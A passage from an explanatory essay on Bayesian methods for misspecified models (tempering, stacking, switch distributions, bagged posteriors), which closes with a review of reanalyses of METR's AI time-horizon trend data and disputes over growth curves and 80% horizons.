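Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) match the posterior's spread to the sandwich covariance. With one parameter, their formula reduces to V/Λ, where Λ is the variance of the score. In the example, this is exactly 0.25. With several parameters, the formula combines the entries of the two matrices into a single number.

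Syring and Martin (2019) aim directly at coverage, using the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by resampling the original one:

1. Draw many datasets of the original size, with replacement.
2. Compute the 95% region of the tempered posterior for each.
3. Count how often these regions contain the maximum likelihood estimate from the original data, which stands in for the unknown pseudo-true value.
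4. Lower η if the share is below 95%, raise it if the share is above 95%, and repeat until it settles.

This takes more computing than the formulas. Wu and Martin acknowledge that nobody has proved that it delivers the intended coverage.

### Wu and Martin's comparison

Wu and Martin compared these three methods with SafeBayes. When estimating a normal mean, as the assumed variance moved further from the true one, coverage stayed at 95% for the sandwich and bootstrap methods but fell steadily for SafeBayes and information matching.

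They then simulated regressions with four coefficients in which the noise level depended on the first variable. In the most severe version, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 when that variable was in its top 5%, 0.01 when it was in its bottom 5%, and 0.1 otherwise. The model assumed equal noise throughout. The table gives averages over 1,000 datasets, and coverage refers to the joint region for all four coefficients.

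| Method | η, 100 observations | Coverage | η, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information matching | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Sandwich matching | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Sandwich matching made the posterior more confident than ordinary Bayes when it should have made it less confident. This error shrank as the sample grew, which suggests that 100 observations were too few to estimate the two matrices. The squared error of the estimates did not visibly differ between methods, as expected if η mainly changes the posterior's spread.

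The methods differed less under milder versions of the same problem. When the noise was independent of the variables but had heavy tails, three methods stayed between 94% and 97%, while sandwich matching ranged from 81% to 94%.

Bootstrap calibration performed best overall. It had an advantage because it is designed for coverage, the main measure of success. Martin is also one of its inventors.

Even where its overall coverage is 95%, its coverage for individual coefficients is wrong. In the most severe design, the true variance of the first coefficient's estimate is about 3.7 times what the model implies, while the other three variances are about right. The first coefficient therefore needs η = 0.27 and the others need η = 1, so no single value can correct the whole posterior. At the compromise of 0.53, the separate 95% intervals have roughly 84% coverage for the first coefficient and 99%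 for each of the others.

A worse problem appeared in another simulation, which estimated the smallest improvement in a medical measurement at which patients say they feel better. The model was a logistic curve, but the true curve had a different shape. In the most severe case, coverage was 73–75% with 100 patients and 23–29% with 400, because more data narrowed the intervals around a wrong value. None of the four methods for choosing η could correct this.

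Changing the loss function did help. Wu and Martin replaced the logistic model with a loss that counts how often a proposed threshold misclassifies patients, as Bissiri and colleagues' framework allows. With bootstrap calibration, coverage at 400 patients rose to 96%. The intervals were nearly three times as long as under the logistic model, but the squared error was about a quarter lower. With 100 patients, the squared error was 0.55 under the new loss and 0.35 under the logistic model, so the wrong model may still be the better choice for small samples. Using SafeBayes to set η for the same loss gave only 62% coverage at 400 patients.

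Evidence from economic time series is less encouraging for tempering. *General Seemingly Unrelated Local Projections* (2024) simulated 250 observations, about the length of a typical quarterly dataset, and estimated how an economy responds to a shock over time. In simulations without the misspecification that tempering was meant to address, powers below 0.85 made coverage worse. Elsewhere, the gains in coverage were generally minor.

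### Forecasts of new data

Lowering η can widen the interval for a parameter much more than it widens the forecast of the next observation. For a normal mean with a flat prior, the forecast variance is σ²(1 + 1/(ηn)). With 1,000 observations, lowering η from 1 to 0.25 doubles the width of the interval for the mean but raises the forecast variance only from 1.001σ² to 1.004σ².

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues prove a general version in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024; published in *Biometrika* in 2025). If the posterior concentrates around the pseudo-true model, the forecasts for all values of η in any fixed range above zero become practically identical as data accumulate. This holds even if the model is wrong. They add that choosing η by predictive performance is ill-defined, because many values do equally well. In their simulations, cross-validation in small samples mostly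 picked either zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which ignores the prior.

Tempering the posterior therefore cannot calibrate a wrong model's forecasts in large samples. In the example with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 100, η = 0.01 corrects the interval for the mean. But the 95% forecast interval for the next observation is still based on a variance close to 1 and contains only about 16% of new observations. McLatchie and colleagues point to a 2021 proposal by Wu and Martin to temper the model's forecast distribution as well as the posterior. Raising a normal density to the power 0.01 and rescaling it multiplies its variance by 100, which is the right correction here.

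The theorem describes what happens after the posterior has settled on the best model. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, where a lower η greatly reduced the prediction error, the large errors occurred mainly before that point, so the two results need not conflict. McLatchie and colleagues accept that tempering can improve predictions in small samples.

Small samples also show why a very high η is unsafe. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of occurring in each case, and a forecaster observes 11 cases. There is a 31% chance that the event occurs in all 11, and an infinite η then puts the probability of a failure in the next case at zero. With a uniform prior, η = 1 puts it at 7.7% and η = 0.5 puts it at 13%.

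How much data counts as a large sample also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. With 100 observations spread evenly along a straight line, known noise and a flat prior, lowering η from 1 to 0.25 widens the forecast interval by about 6% at the end of the data. It widens the interval by 29% one full series length beyond the data, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance. Tempering may therefore matter more for a long extrapolation than the results on predicting the next observation suggest.

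The theorem does not cover coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate. But coarsening can also have little effect on the next forecast. For normal data with an unknown mean and α = 50, the forecast variance levels off at 1.02σ² as data accumulate, so the interval ends up only 1% wider than if the mean were known.

### Powers above 1

In Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution over the network's weights, powers above 1 have sometimes given better predictions than ordinary Bayes. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect because, in the analogy with physics, a higher power corresponds to a lower temperature. The effect conflicts with the usual advice to use a power below 1 when the model may be wrong.

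McLatchie and colleagues connect the effect to their own result that forecasts barely change once η passes a threshold, and argue that the effect extends well beyond neural networks. Their result explains the effect only partly, because a theorem that different powers predict equally well does not explain cases in which a power above 1 predicts better. They also acknowledge that their assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks, because different weights can produce the same predictions.

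In simpler models, a power above 1 may be justified when the prior is poor, because a higher power reduces the prior's influence, or when the model assumes too much noise. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, where the assumed standard deviation is 1 and the true one is 0.5, correct coverage requires a power of η = 4. SafeBayes is limited to powers up to 1, so it cannot make that correction.

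## Larger model families, stacking and switching

If every model is a straight line, lowering η will not produce a curve. A forecaster who suspects the models are at fault can instead change the list of models, the way they are weighted, the assumption that one model stays best throughout, or the dataset.

### Checking a model and enlarging it

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that comparing posterior probabilities does not reveal what is wrong with the models on the list. They recommend comparing the fitted model directly with the data, in what they call a posterior predictive check:

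1. Draw parameter values from the posterior.
2. Use each draw to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. In each simulated dataset, calculate a feature that matters for the forecast, such as the correlation between neighbouring errors.
4. See whether the value in the real data is typical of the simulated values.

This kind of check doesn't need a rival model. Physicists at the start of the 20th century knew from anomalies such as Mercury's orbit that Newtonian physics had problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

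Gelman and Shalizi give an example from research on US elections. The first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the survey data showed a poor fit, so the researchers gave each state its own income effect. They then found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The new model also failed when they wanted estimates for separate ethnic groups after the 2008 election, so they enlarged it again. This example shows that checks can find important errors, but it comes from Gelman's own research and doesn't show how often checks miss an error.

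Model checks often miss problems in short series. If errors are independent, the correlation between neighbouring errors in a series of 11 has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an observed correlation of 0.4 would be unremarkable. In a series of 100, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the same correlation would be strong evidence against independence.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger model that contains both candidate models as special cases, rather than choose between the two or average them. For example, a straight trend and a bending one can both be described by a curve with a coefficient for the bend, which is zero for the straight line. The larger model also includes the intermediate models that Oelrich and colleagues recommend. The noise part of the model can also be expanded, and allowing two noise levels could accommodate the in-liers in Grünwald and van Ommen's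 regressions.

Adding a coefficient spreads the prior over more possibilities, which brings the usual penalty for complexity. For a long extrapolation, the more serious problem is that the same data must estimate another coefficient. With many evenly spaced observations and independent errors, adding a quadratic term to a straight line makes the standard error of the fitted curve 1.5 times as large at the end of the data and 5.6 times as large one full series length later. The straight line's narrower interval is better only if the trend is actually straight.

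Enlarging a model after seeing the data also creates a problem like that of the forgotten 2,047 rules. The enlarged model's posterior probability does not account for the other enlargements the forecaster would have tried if the data had looked different.

It is also impossible to keep enlarging a model family until nothing is missing. Gelman and Shalizi write that a prior over every model compatible with their knowledge would be "a mess we simply could not work with". They are sympathetic to nonparametric models but warn that these models' intervals may not have the stated coverage, even in large samples.

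### Stacking

Yao and colleagues also regard a larger model as the ideal, but building one can take a lot of work. Stacking combines models that have already been fitted separately. It chooses weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none negative and together adding up to one, that maximize

Σᵢ log [ w₁p₁(yᵢ | the other data) + w₂p₂(yᵢ | the other data) + … ]

Here pₖ(yᵢ | the other data) is the probability, or probability density, that model k gives to observation i after learning from all the other observations. The weights therefore minimize the log loss of the blend on held-out points. Because stacking chooses weights by the performance of the blend, rather than of each model separately as in model averaging, it can keep two poor models whose errors offset each other.

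Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with the same variance and means of 1 through 8. As data accumulate, model averaging converges to the candidate with mean 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats. A blend of 60% of that candidate and 40% of the one with mean 4 has the right mean and a slightly too large variance of 1.24, but its KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. In their simulations, stacking had better log scores than model averaging except in extremely small samples.

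Stacking is also unaffected by duplicate models. With 15 observations, the data favour the candidate with mean 3 over the one with mean 4 by about 4.5 to 1 on average. If the second candidate were listed five times, with equal prior probability for each entry, model averaging would favour it instead. Similarly, if a forecaster lists many similar exponential curves and one accelerating curve, model averaging gives too much weight to exponential growth unless the prior corrects for the duplication.

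A harder test used an outcome that depended on 15 variables. When each model contained only one of the variables, so every model was wrong, stacking predicted best at nearly all sample sizes from 5 to 200. In a second version, the models contained the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so the last model was correct. In larger samples, nearly every method identified the correct model, but model averaging did not, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the priors for the coefficients. Stacking was unstable when the sample was very small.

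They also compared stacking with a larger model that estimates the weights and the parameters of three regressions together. With 4 to 50 observations, stacking predicted better, and the larger model took about 30 times as long to run. When there are few observations, fitting simple models separately and then combining them can work better than fitting one larger model.

Yao and colleagues used stacking to predict whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh would switch from an arsenic-contaminated well to a safer one. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible curve, but 9% to a simple model that is a special case of it. The simple model partly corrected an implausible dip in the flexible curve at very short distances. A stacking weight therefore measures what a model adds to the blend, not the probability that the model is true.

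The second application concerned two theories of how people vote for the US Senate. In one, voters prefer the candidate closest to their own position, and in the other, they prefer a candidate on their side of the centre who takes a stronger position. Stacking gave almost no weight to any model that used closeness. But none of the models included both factors, as the kind Gelman and Shalizi would build does.

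### Where stacking fails

Stacking needs enough held-out points to estimate the weights. In the invented example of steady and accelerating growth, the best blend gives accelerating growth a weight of two thirds. With 11 systems, stacking gives all the weight to one hypothesis in 37% of datasets. With 500 systems, the weight on accelerating growth is typically within about 0.07 of two thirds.

That example is an easy case because neither hypothesis has parameters to fit. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of held-out performance were poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. By that rule, a trend curve with three parameters needs at least 15 observations, more than the 11 in METR's trend of January 2026. According to Sivula and Magnusson (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, the uncertainty of such comparisons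 is hard to estimate when the dataset is small, the models are misspecified or their predictions are similar. All three conditions can apply to competing trend curves, and the usual standard error is often too small.

Forecasters can stabilize the weights with a prior that keeps them away from zero and one. Yao and colleagues also propose a simpler method, which weights each model by its own held-out score and averages those weights over many random reweightings of the data. In their simulations, this method predicted less well than stacking, but better than ordinary model averaging when every model was wrong.

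Dependent observations create a different problem, because the points on either side of a held-out one contain much of the information needed to predict it. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, someone who knows both neighbours can predict the missing error with a standard deviation 0.47 times that of a single error. For an error ten steps beyond the end of the series, the figure is 0.99. Stacking on held-out points in the middle of the series therefore rewards models that fill gaps well, even if they extrapolate badly.

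Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) add in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* that leaving out one point at a time requires forecasting each point with knowledge of later data, which a weather forecaster, for example, may be unable to do. The alternative is to score only forecasts made from earlier data, as Geweke and Amisano did to weight time-series models. This leaves fewer points to score, and success one step ahead is weak evidence about a forecast ten steps ahead.

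Even with unlimited data, the right forecast may not be a weighted average of the listed ones. For example, if every trend curve on the list is too low in 2030, any weighted average of them is too low as well. Yao and colleagues acknowledge, and Yoo (2018) repeats in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, that a weighted average cannot reproduce an outcome that is the sum of several influences when each model covers only one of them. The regression with 15 variables was such a case, and stacking did best there but did not find the true distribution. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* reports that dropping the requirement that weights add up to one may improve predictions when the true model is missing. This is easier for single-number forecasts than for whole distributions, whose probabilities must still add up to one.

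### When the best model changes

Model averaging and stacking are both designed to find one answer for the whole dataset, but the best model can change partway through. Van Erven and colleagues compared two models that predict each character of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, a simple one that uses the previous character and a complex one that uses the previous two. The simple model had fewer probabilities to learn, and after 100,000 characters its total log loss was about 40,000 bits lower. From then on the complex model predicted better, but model averaging still relied on the simple one until their total losses were equal, at about 310,000 characters. The guarantee on total log loss still held, because it only limits the loss relative to using the same model throughout.

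Van Erven and colleagues' remedy, the switch distribution, puts the prior on sequences of models, such as "the simple model for 100,000 characters, then the complex one", and updates it as usual. One prior they suggest gives a first switch at time t a probability of 1/(t(t + 1)). Specifying a switch at character 100,000 therefore takes about 33 bits, plus a few more for the number of switches and the models used, which is far less than the 40,000 bits the switch saves. In the experiment, the switch distribution started to follow the complex model almost as soon as that model began to predict better.

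If one of the models is true, the switch distribution will eventually settle on it, under slightly stronger conditions than ordinary Bayes requires. When the models can only approximate the truth, van Erven and colleagues prove that the switch distribution converges at the best possible rate in some problems, including estimating a distribution with histograms. For regression, they could verify the conditions only in special cases.

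Some subjective Bayesians told Van Erven and colleagues that the example was "garbage in, garbage out", and that the forecaster should find better models and priors. The researchers agree that better models are preferable when available. But they point out that a Bayesian who believed the original prior would have given the switch distribution at most a 2^(−40,000) chance of winning by 40,000 bits, although reversals of this kind are common in practice.

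In that example the source of the data stayed the same and the models learned at different speeds. Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1995, is for data whose source changes. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes its goal as predicting as well as someone who, with hindsight, splits the data into segments and picks a model for each. After every ordinary update, fixed share takes a fixed proportion of each model's probability and divides it among the other models.

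Suppose that models A and B start with equal probability and that each of the first 40 outcomes favours A by half a bit. Ordinary Bayes then gives A odds of 2²⁰, or about a million to one. If every later outcome favours B by half a bit, the odds take another 40 outcomes to return to even. Under fixed share with a switching rate of 5%, A's probability never rises above about 85%, and B overtakes A at the fifth outcome favouring B.

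| Contrary outcomes | Odds on A, ordinary Bayes | Probability of A, fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1 | 68% |
| 4 | 262,144 to 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 185,364 to 1 | 43% |
| 10 | 32,768 to 1 | 21% |
| 40 | 1 to 1 | 15% |

The exact number of outcomes depends on what "5%" means. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) uses a version in which some of the shared probability returns to the model it came from. With two models, only 2.5% of each model's probability then moves to the other model each time, and B needs six outcomes to overtake.

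Fixed share reacts faster to a change, but it can lose more than ordinary Bayes when nothing changes. Over the 80 outcomes in the example, ordinary Bayes loses 20 bits more than a forecaster who switched from A to B at the right moment. Fixed share loses at most 11.1 bits more than that forecaster, according to the form of Herbster and Warmuth's bound described in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013). If A had stayed best throughout, fixed share could have lost almost 7 bits more than A, while ordinary Bayes would have lost at most 1 bit more. Fixed share's extra loss can keep growing with the number of outcomes, whereas the switch distribution makes switches rarer over time and allows them to stop.

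The switching rate also matters for long-range forecasts, because the forecaster has to allow for future switches. At a rate of 5%, a probability of 85% for A today falls to 54%, close to even, for the outcome 20 steps ahead. Lowering the rate makes the long-range forecast more definite but slows the response to a real change. A short series with at most one change gives little guidance on which rate to choose.

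Switching also requires a good model to switch to. Gelman and Shalizi note that guarantees of this type cover only success on past data, not extrapolation to new cases.

### Averaging posteriors over resampled data

BayesBag keeps the same models but draws many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, computes an ordinary posterior for each and averages the posteriors. Biologists proposed it in 2002 and 2003 for inferring evolutionary trees, the problem in which Yang and Zhu studied extreme probabilities. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, developed the theory and found that 50 to 100 resampled datasets are enough in practice.

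The variance of the averaged posterior is the sum of two parts: the average variance within the separate posteriors, and the variance of their centres. The first part comes from the model. The second comes from how much the estimate varies between datasets, which resampling measures without relying on the model's noise assumptions. For a normal mean with assumed variance σ², true variance σ*² and n observations, the total in large samples is

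(σ² + σ*²) / n

In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, where the assumed variance σ² is 1 and the true variance σ*² is 100, averaging the posteriors from resampled datasets raises the coverage of 95% intervals from 16% to 95%. If the model is correct, the averaged posterior has twice the variance it should, and the intervals are too wide, with 99.4% coverage. Huggins and Miller correct this by changing the size of the resampled datasets from n to (1 + σ²/σ*²)n, which is 2n for a correct model and 1.01n in the example. The forecaster can estimate this size from the ordinary and averaged posteriors, and an estimate well below 2n is a sign that the ordinary posterior is overconfident.

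In linear regressions with 10 variables and mostly 50 observations, BayesBag estimated the coefficients at least as well as ordinary Bayes in almost every setting. It helped most when the prior was much too strong or when the model wrongly assumed a linear relationship. It did noticeably worse only on squared error when the variables were heavily correlated, and even then its uncertainty estimates were better.

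The method also makes extreme model probabilities rare. In Yang and Zhu's coin example, the surplus of heads varies about as much between resampled datasets as between real ones. As a result, in large samples the averaged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and it exceeds 99% for one hypothesis or the other in only about 2% of datasets. The probability still doesn't settle at 50%, so a value of 80% for one hypothesis means little.

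Huggins and Miller's theory assumes independent observations, and resampling observations one at a time destroys any dependence between them. With the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, BayesBag would raise the coverage of a nominal 95% interval for the mean from 49% to only 64%. Resampling blocks of neighbouring observations might do better, but Huggins and Miller leave time series to future work. A short series also provides little to resample, since 11 draws with replacement from 11 observations contain about seven different ones on average. In large samples, the averaged posterior has the same centre as the ordinary one, so BayesBag cannot correct a trend with the wrong shape.

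### Models that nobody has listed

All these methods need a list of models. A forecaster who doubts the list may want to reserve some probability for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. But Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under every hypothesis, and "something else" does not give one. Gelman and Shalizi add that the catch-all would generally change the posterior substantially, even if someone could calculate its likelihood.

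The invented example of two jumps shows how large these effects can be. Suppose a forecaster reserves 10% for the catch-all and splits the rest as before, so steady growth has 72% and accelerating growth 18%. If the catch-all gives the two jumps a probability of 1%, its posterior is 1.3%. If it gives them 25%, its posterior is 25%, and if it gives them 100%, its posterior is 58%. The forecaster cannot determine from the data which figure to use. They can choose one, for instance by treating all sequences of outcomes as equally probable, but that makes the catch-all one more listed model. The reserved 10% also provides no forecast for the next system until the forecaster decides what the catch-all predicts.

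The catch-all does not change the odds between the two listed hypotheses, steady and accelerating growth. It is most useful as a reminder that those odds assume one of the two is right.

Robust Bayesian analysis, by contrast, updates a set of priors and reports the range of answers. Theories of imprecise probability go further and treat the range as the forecaster's state of belief. Suppose the prior probability of accelerating growth could be anything from 5% to 50%. After two jumps, the posterior lies between 25% and 86%. The chance that the next system jumps lies between 27% and 46%, so someone who would act on any chance above 40% can't tell from the range whether to act.

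A larger set of priors does not necessarily help. If it includes every prior from 0 to 1, the posteriors also range from 0 to 1, whatever the data. With a narrower set, the range shrinks as data accumulate, but it may shrink around a wrong answer. If jumps happen 40% of the time, for example, every prior between 5% and 50% eventually leads to the same 50% forecast. When the priors lead to the same forecast, the choice of prior no longer matters, but the models may still be wrong.

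Combining the two ideas at least allows for unlisted models. The forecaster gives the catch-all a prior probability of 10% and lets its likelihood take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose that 4 of 11 systems jump. The probability of that exact sequence is below 0.05% under both listed hypotheses, so the posterior for the catch-all could be anything from 0 to 99.7%. More data would widen this range. To narrow it, the forecaster has to limit what an unlisted model could predict.

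When data cannot determine a quantity, Gelman and Shalizi find it "somewhat dubious" to claim that a prior resolves the problem. They think reporting bounds on the quantity, an approach pioneered by the economist Charles Manski, acknowledges the uncertainty more openly.

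## Reanalyses of the data on AI time horizons

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and other researchers have since reanalysed the data with larger statistical models, more flexible curves and scores on held-out data. They find similar rates of past growth. But their estimates of a single AI system's time horizon can differ by a factor of two or more, and they disagree about how the trend will continue.

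### From task attempts to a doubling time

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. Its Time Horizon 1.1 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without usable times.

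This step assumes that the lengths are accurate and that ignoring failed attempts does not distort them. In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. He accepts that counting the failures would make the measured lengths longer.

Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

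P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. These figures are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system released in February 2026.

The curve assumes that the success rate falls in a particular S-shape as the logarithm of task length increases, and that repeated attempts at a task are independent. The attempts are clearly not independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if they were, a system would always succeed or always fail on about 60% of the tasks it tried, but the actual figure is 83%. METR's intervals account for some of this dependence, because METR computes them by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts.

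METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting system's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The fit treats the horizons as exact and the doubling time as constant.

### The break in 2024

In METR's January 2026 results, the estimated doubling time is shorter when the trend line starts in a later year. If the doubling time were constant, the estimate would be about the same for any starting year.

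| Systems released since | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The 2019 figure for the new tasks uses the old estimates for systems released before 2023, which METR did not retest. On the old tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps the interval of 162 to 223 days for the whole series. On the new tasks, it is 107 to 161 days, just below the interval for the whole series. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, because switching to the new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper.

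The research group Epoch AI tested for acceleration in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by fitting eight curve shapes to the earlier data and scoring each curve's predictions for later data. It then added an observation and repeated the process. It did this for four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks without using human times.

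On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. Reasoning systems, the first of which was OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, work through a problem step by step before answering. The line for reasoning systems starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. For any single measure, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

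Another Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, uses data to December 2025 and puts the break in the index at around April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with the best scores rising about 90% faster afterwards. A break estimated from so few leading systems can easily be off by some months. Epoch also acknowledges that its reasoning label covers several changes that came close together, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

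The evidence for a change in 2024 is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't show how long the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

### Four shapes for the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) compares steady with accelerating growth using an item-response model, which test designers use to score exams. Each AI system has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss lets ability follow one of four curves over time. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches each of two time horizons at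 50% success.

| Shape of ability over time | What it implies for horizons | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential growth | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Growth that may speed up or slow down | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Superexponential growth | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Growth towards a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

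Moss connects the 125-year level with the automated coder in the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

The four shapes' leave-one-out scores differ by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as no real difference. These scores are sums of log probabilities, so a forecaster who exponentiated them to get model weights would turn 6 points into odds of about 400 to one. Those odds would be overconfident, because the scores are weak evidence of how well each shape predicts future systems. When one result is left out, the same system's other results stay in the data. Epoch's method of predicting later releases from earlier ones is closer to forecasting future systems, and it also did not rule out several accelerating curves.

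Moss also tried a curve on which the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the estimate mostly reflects what was assumed beforehand. The power-law model favoured acceleration over slowing, but this result depends on the choice of model, because the saturating curve fitted about as well.

A METR researcher replied that Moss had used only the newer data, and guessed that an exponential and a slightly faster power law would fit best over the full period since 2019. Moss refitted the models to all the data. Their scores then differed by at most about 3 points, and a single smooth curve fit poorly around a bend near the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

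METR defends the exponential on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is good evidence against growth by a constant number of minutes per year, but weaker evidence against moderate acceleration, because METR's comparison did not include a curve like Moss's quadratic and ended before many of the fast-growing systems appeared.

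### Has growth already passed its inflection point?

Ge and colleagues argue that the data do not support exponential growth, even in the short term. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting systems. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

Much of that gap comes from the choice of units. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons the most weight, while METR fits its line to logarithms. In minutes, overestimating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by a factor of three adds only about 117. In logarithms, the GPT-4 error counts about 36 times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge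 that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

The simple S-curve soon proved too low. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here was June 2025. METR's estimates just before and after that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours (720 minutes) in February 2026. Even METR's lowest adjusted estimate for that system, which uses only private tasks and corrects for errors in their lengths, is about 5 hours (300 minutes). In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point with a chart of the next system released after the analysis.

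Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base system and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential until the last one flattens. On this account, AI progress needs a new breakthrough each time the gains from an old one level off. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so nobody could have used earlier data to choose between them. Ge and colleagues kept the main claim in a later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and also called for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

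METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when the curve is fitted only to the rising part. This instability is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means that the rising part can't rule out a ceiling above the data.

Alexander accepts that growth must level off eventually and asks when. He suggests that if we know nothing about a trend's causes, we should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under the distribution he assumes, the chance that a trend t years old ends within another s years is s/(t + s). For a trend that began in 2019, the chance of it ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But t is the time since the trend last changed, and if that was in the spring of 2024, the chance is about 50%. The formula also doesn't predict whether the next change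 will be a slowdown or another acceleration.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. He distinguished two meanings of "80% success". A system's typical horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. Its marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. The two are equal at 50% success, but at 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than very easy ones can raise it.

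For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. He took METR's published figure of 15 minutes to be roughly the typical horizon. The METR researcher answered that METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so its figure is closer to the marginal horizon. Moss conceded that he was wrong to call it typical, but doubted that it matched the marginal horizon either.

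A statistician who works with METR then described a separate Bayesian model. It used the marginal definition, as Moss recommended, but gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading systems. The statistician suggested that the two models give different results because of how they treat tasks that no human has completed under timed conditions. Moss's model takes the estimated length of such a task as exact, so it treats errors in the estimates as real differences in difficulty, and more variation in difficulty shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician had heard that, for some of the tasks with both an estimate and real human times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the real times.

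Moss thinks current estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on the prior. Better data on how long tasks take humans could settle much of this disagreement. A tenfold error in the horizon shifts forecast dates less than its size suggests. Moss puts the shift at no more than about a year, but in his own tables, replacing the typical definition with the marginal one causes delays of 10 to 20 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon drops from 21 minutes to 0.8 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

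### How modelling choices move the horizons

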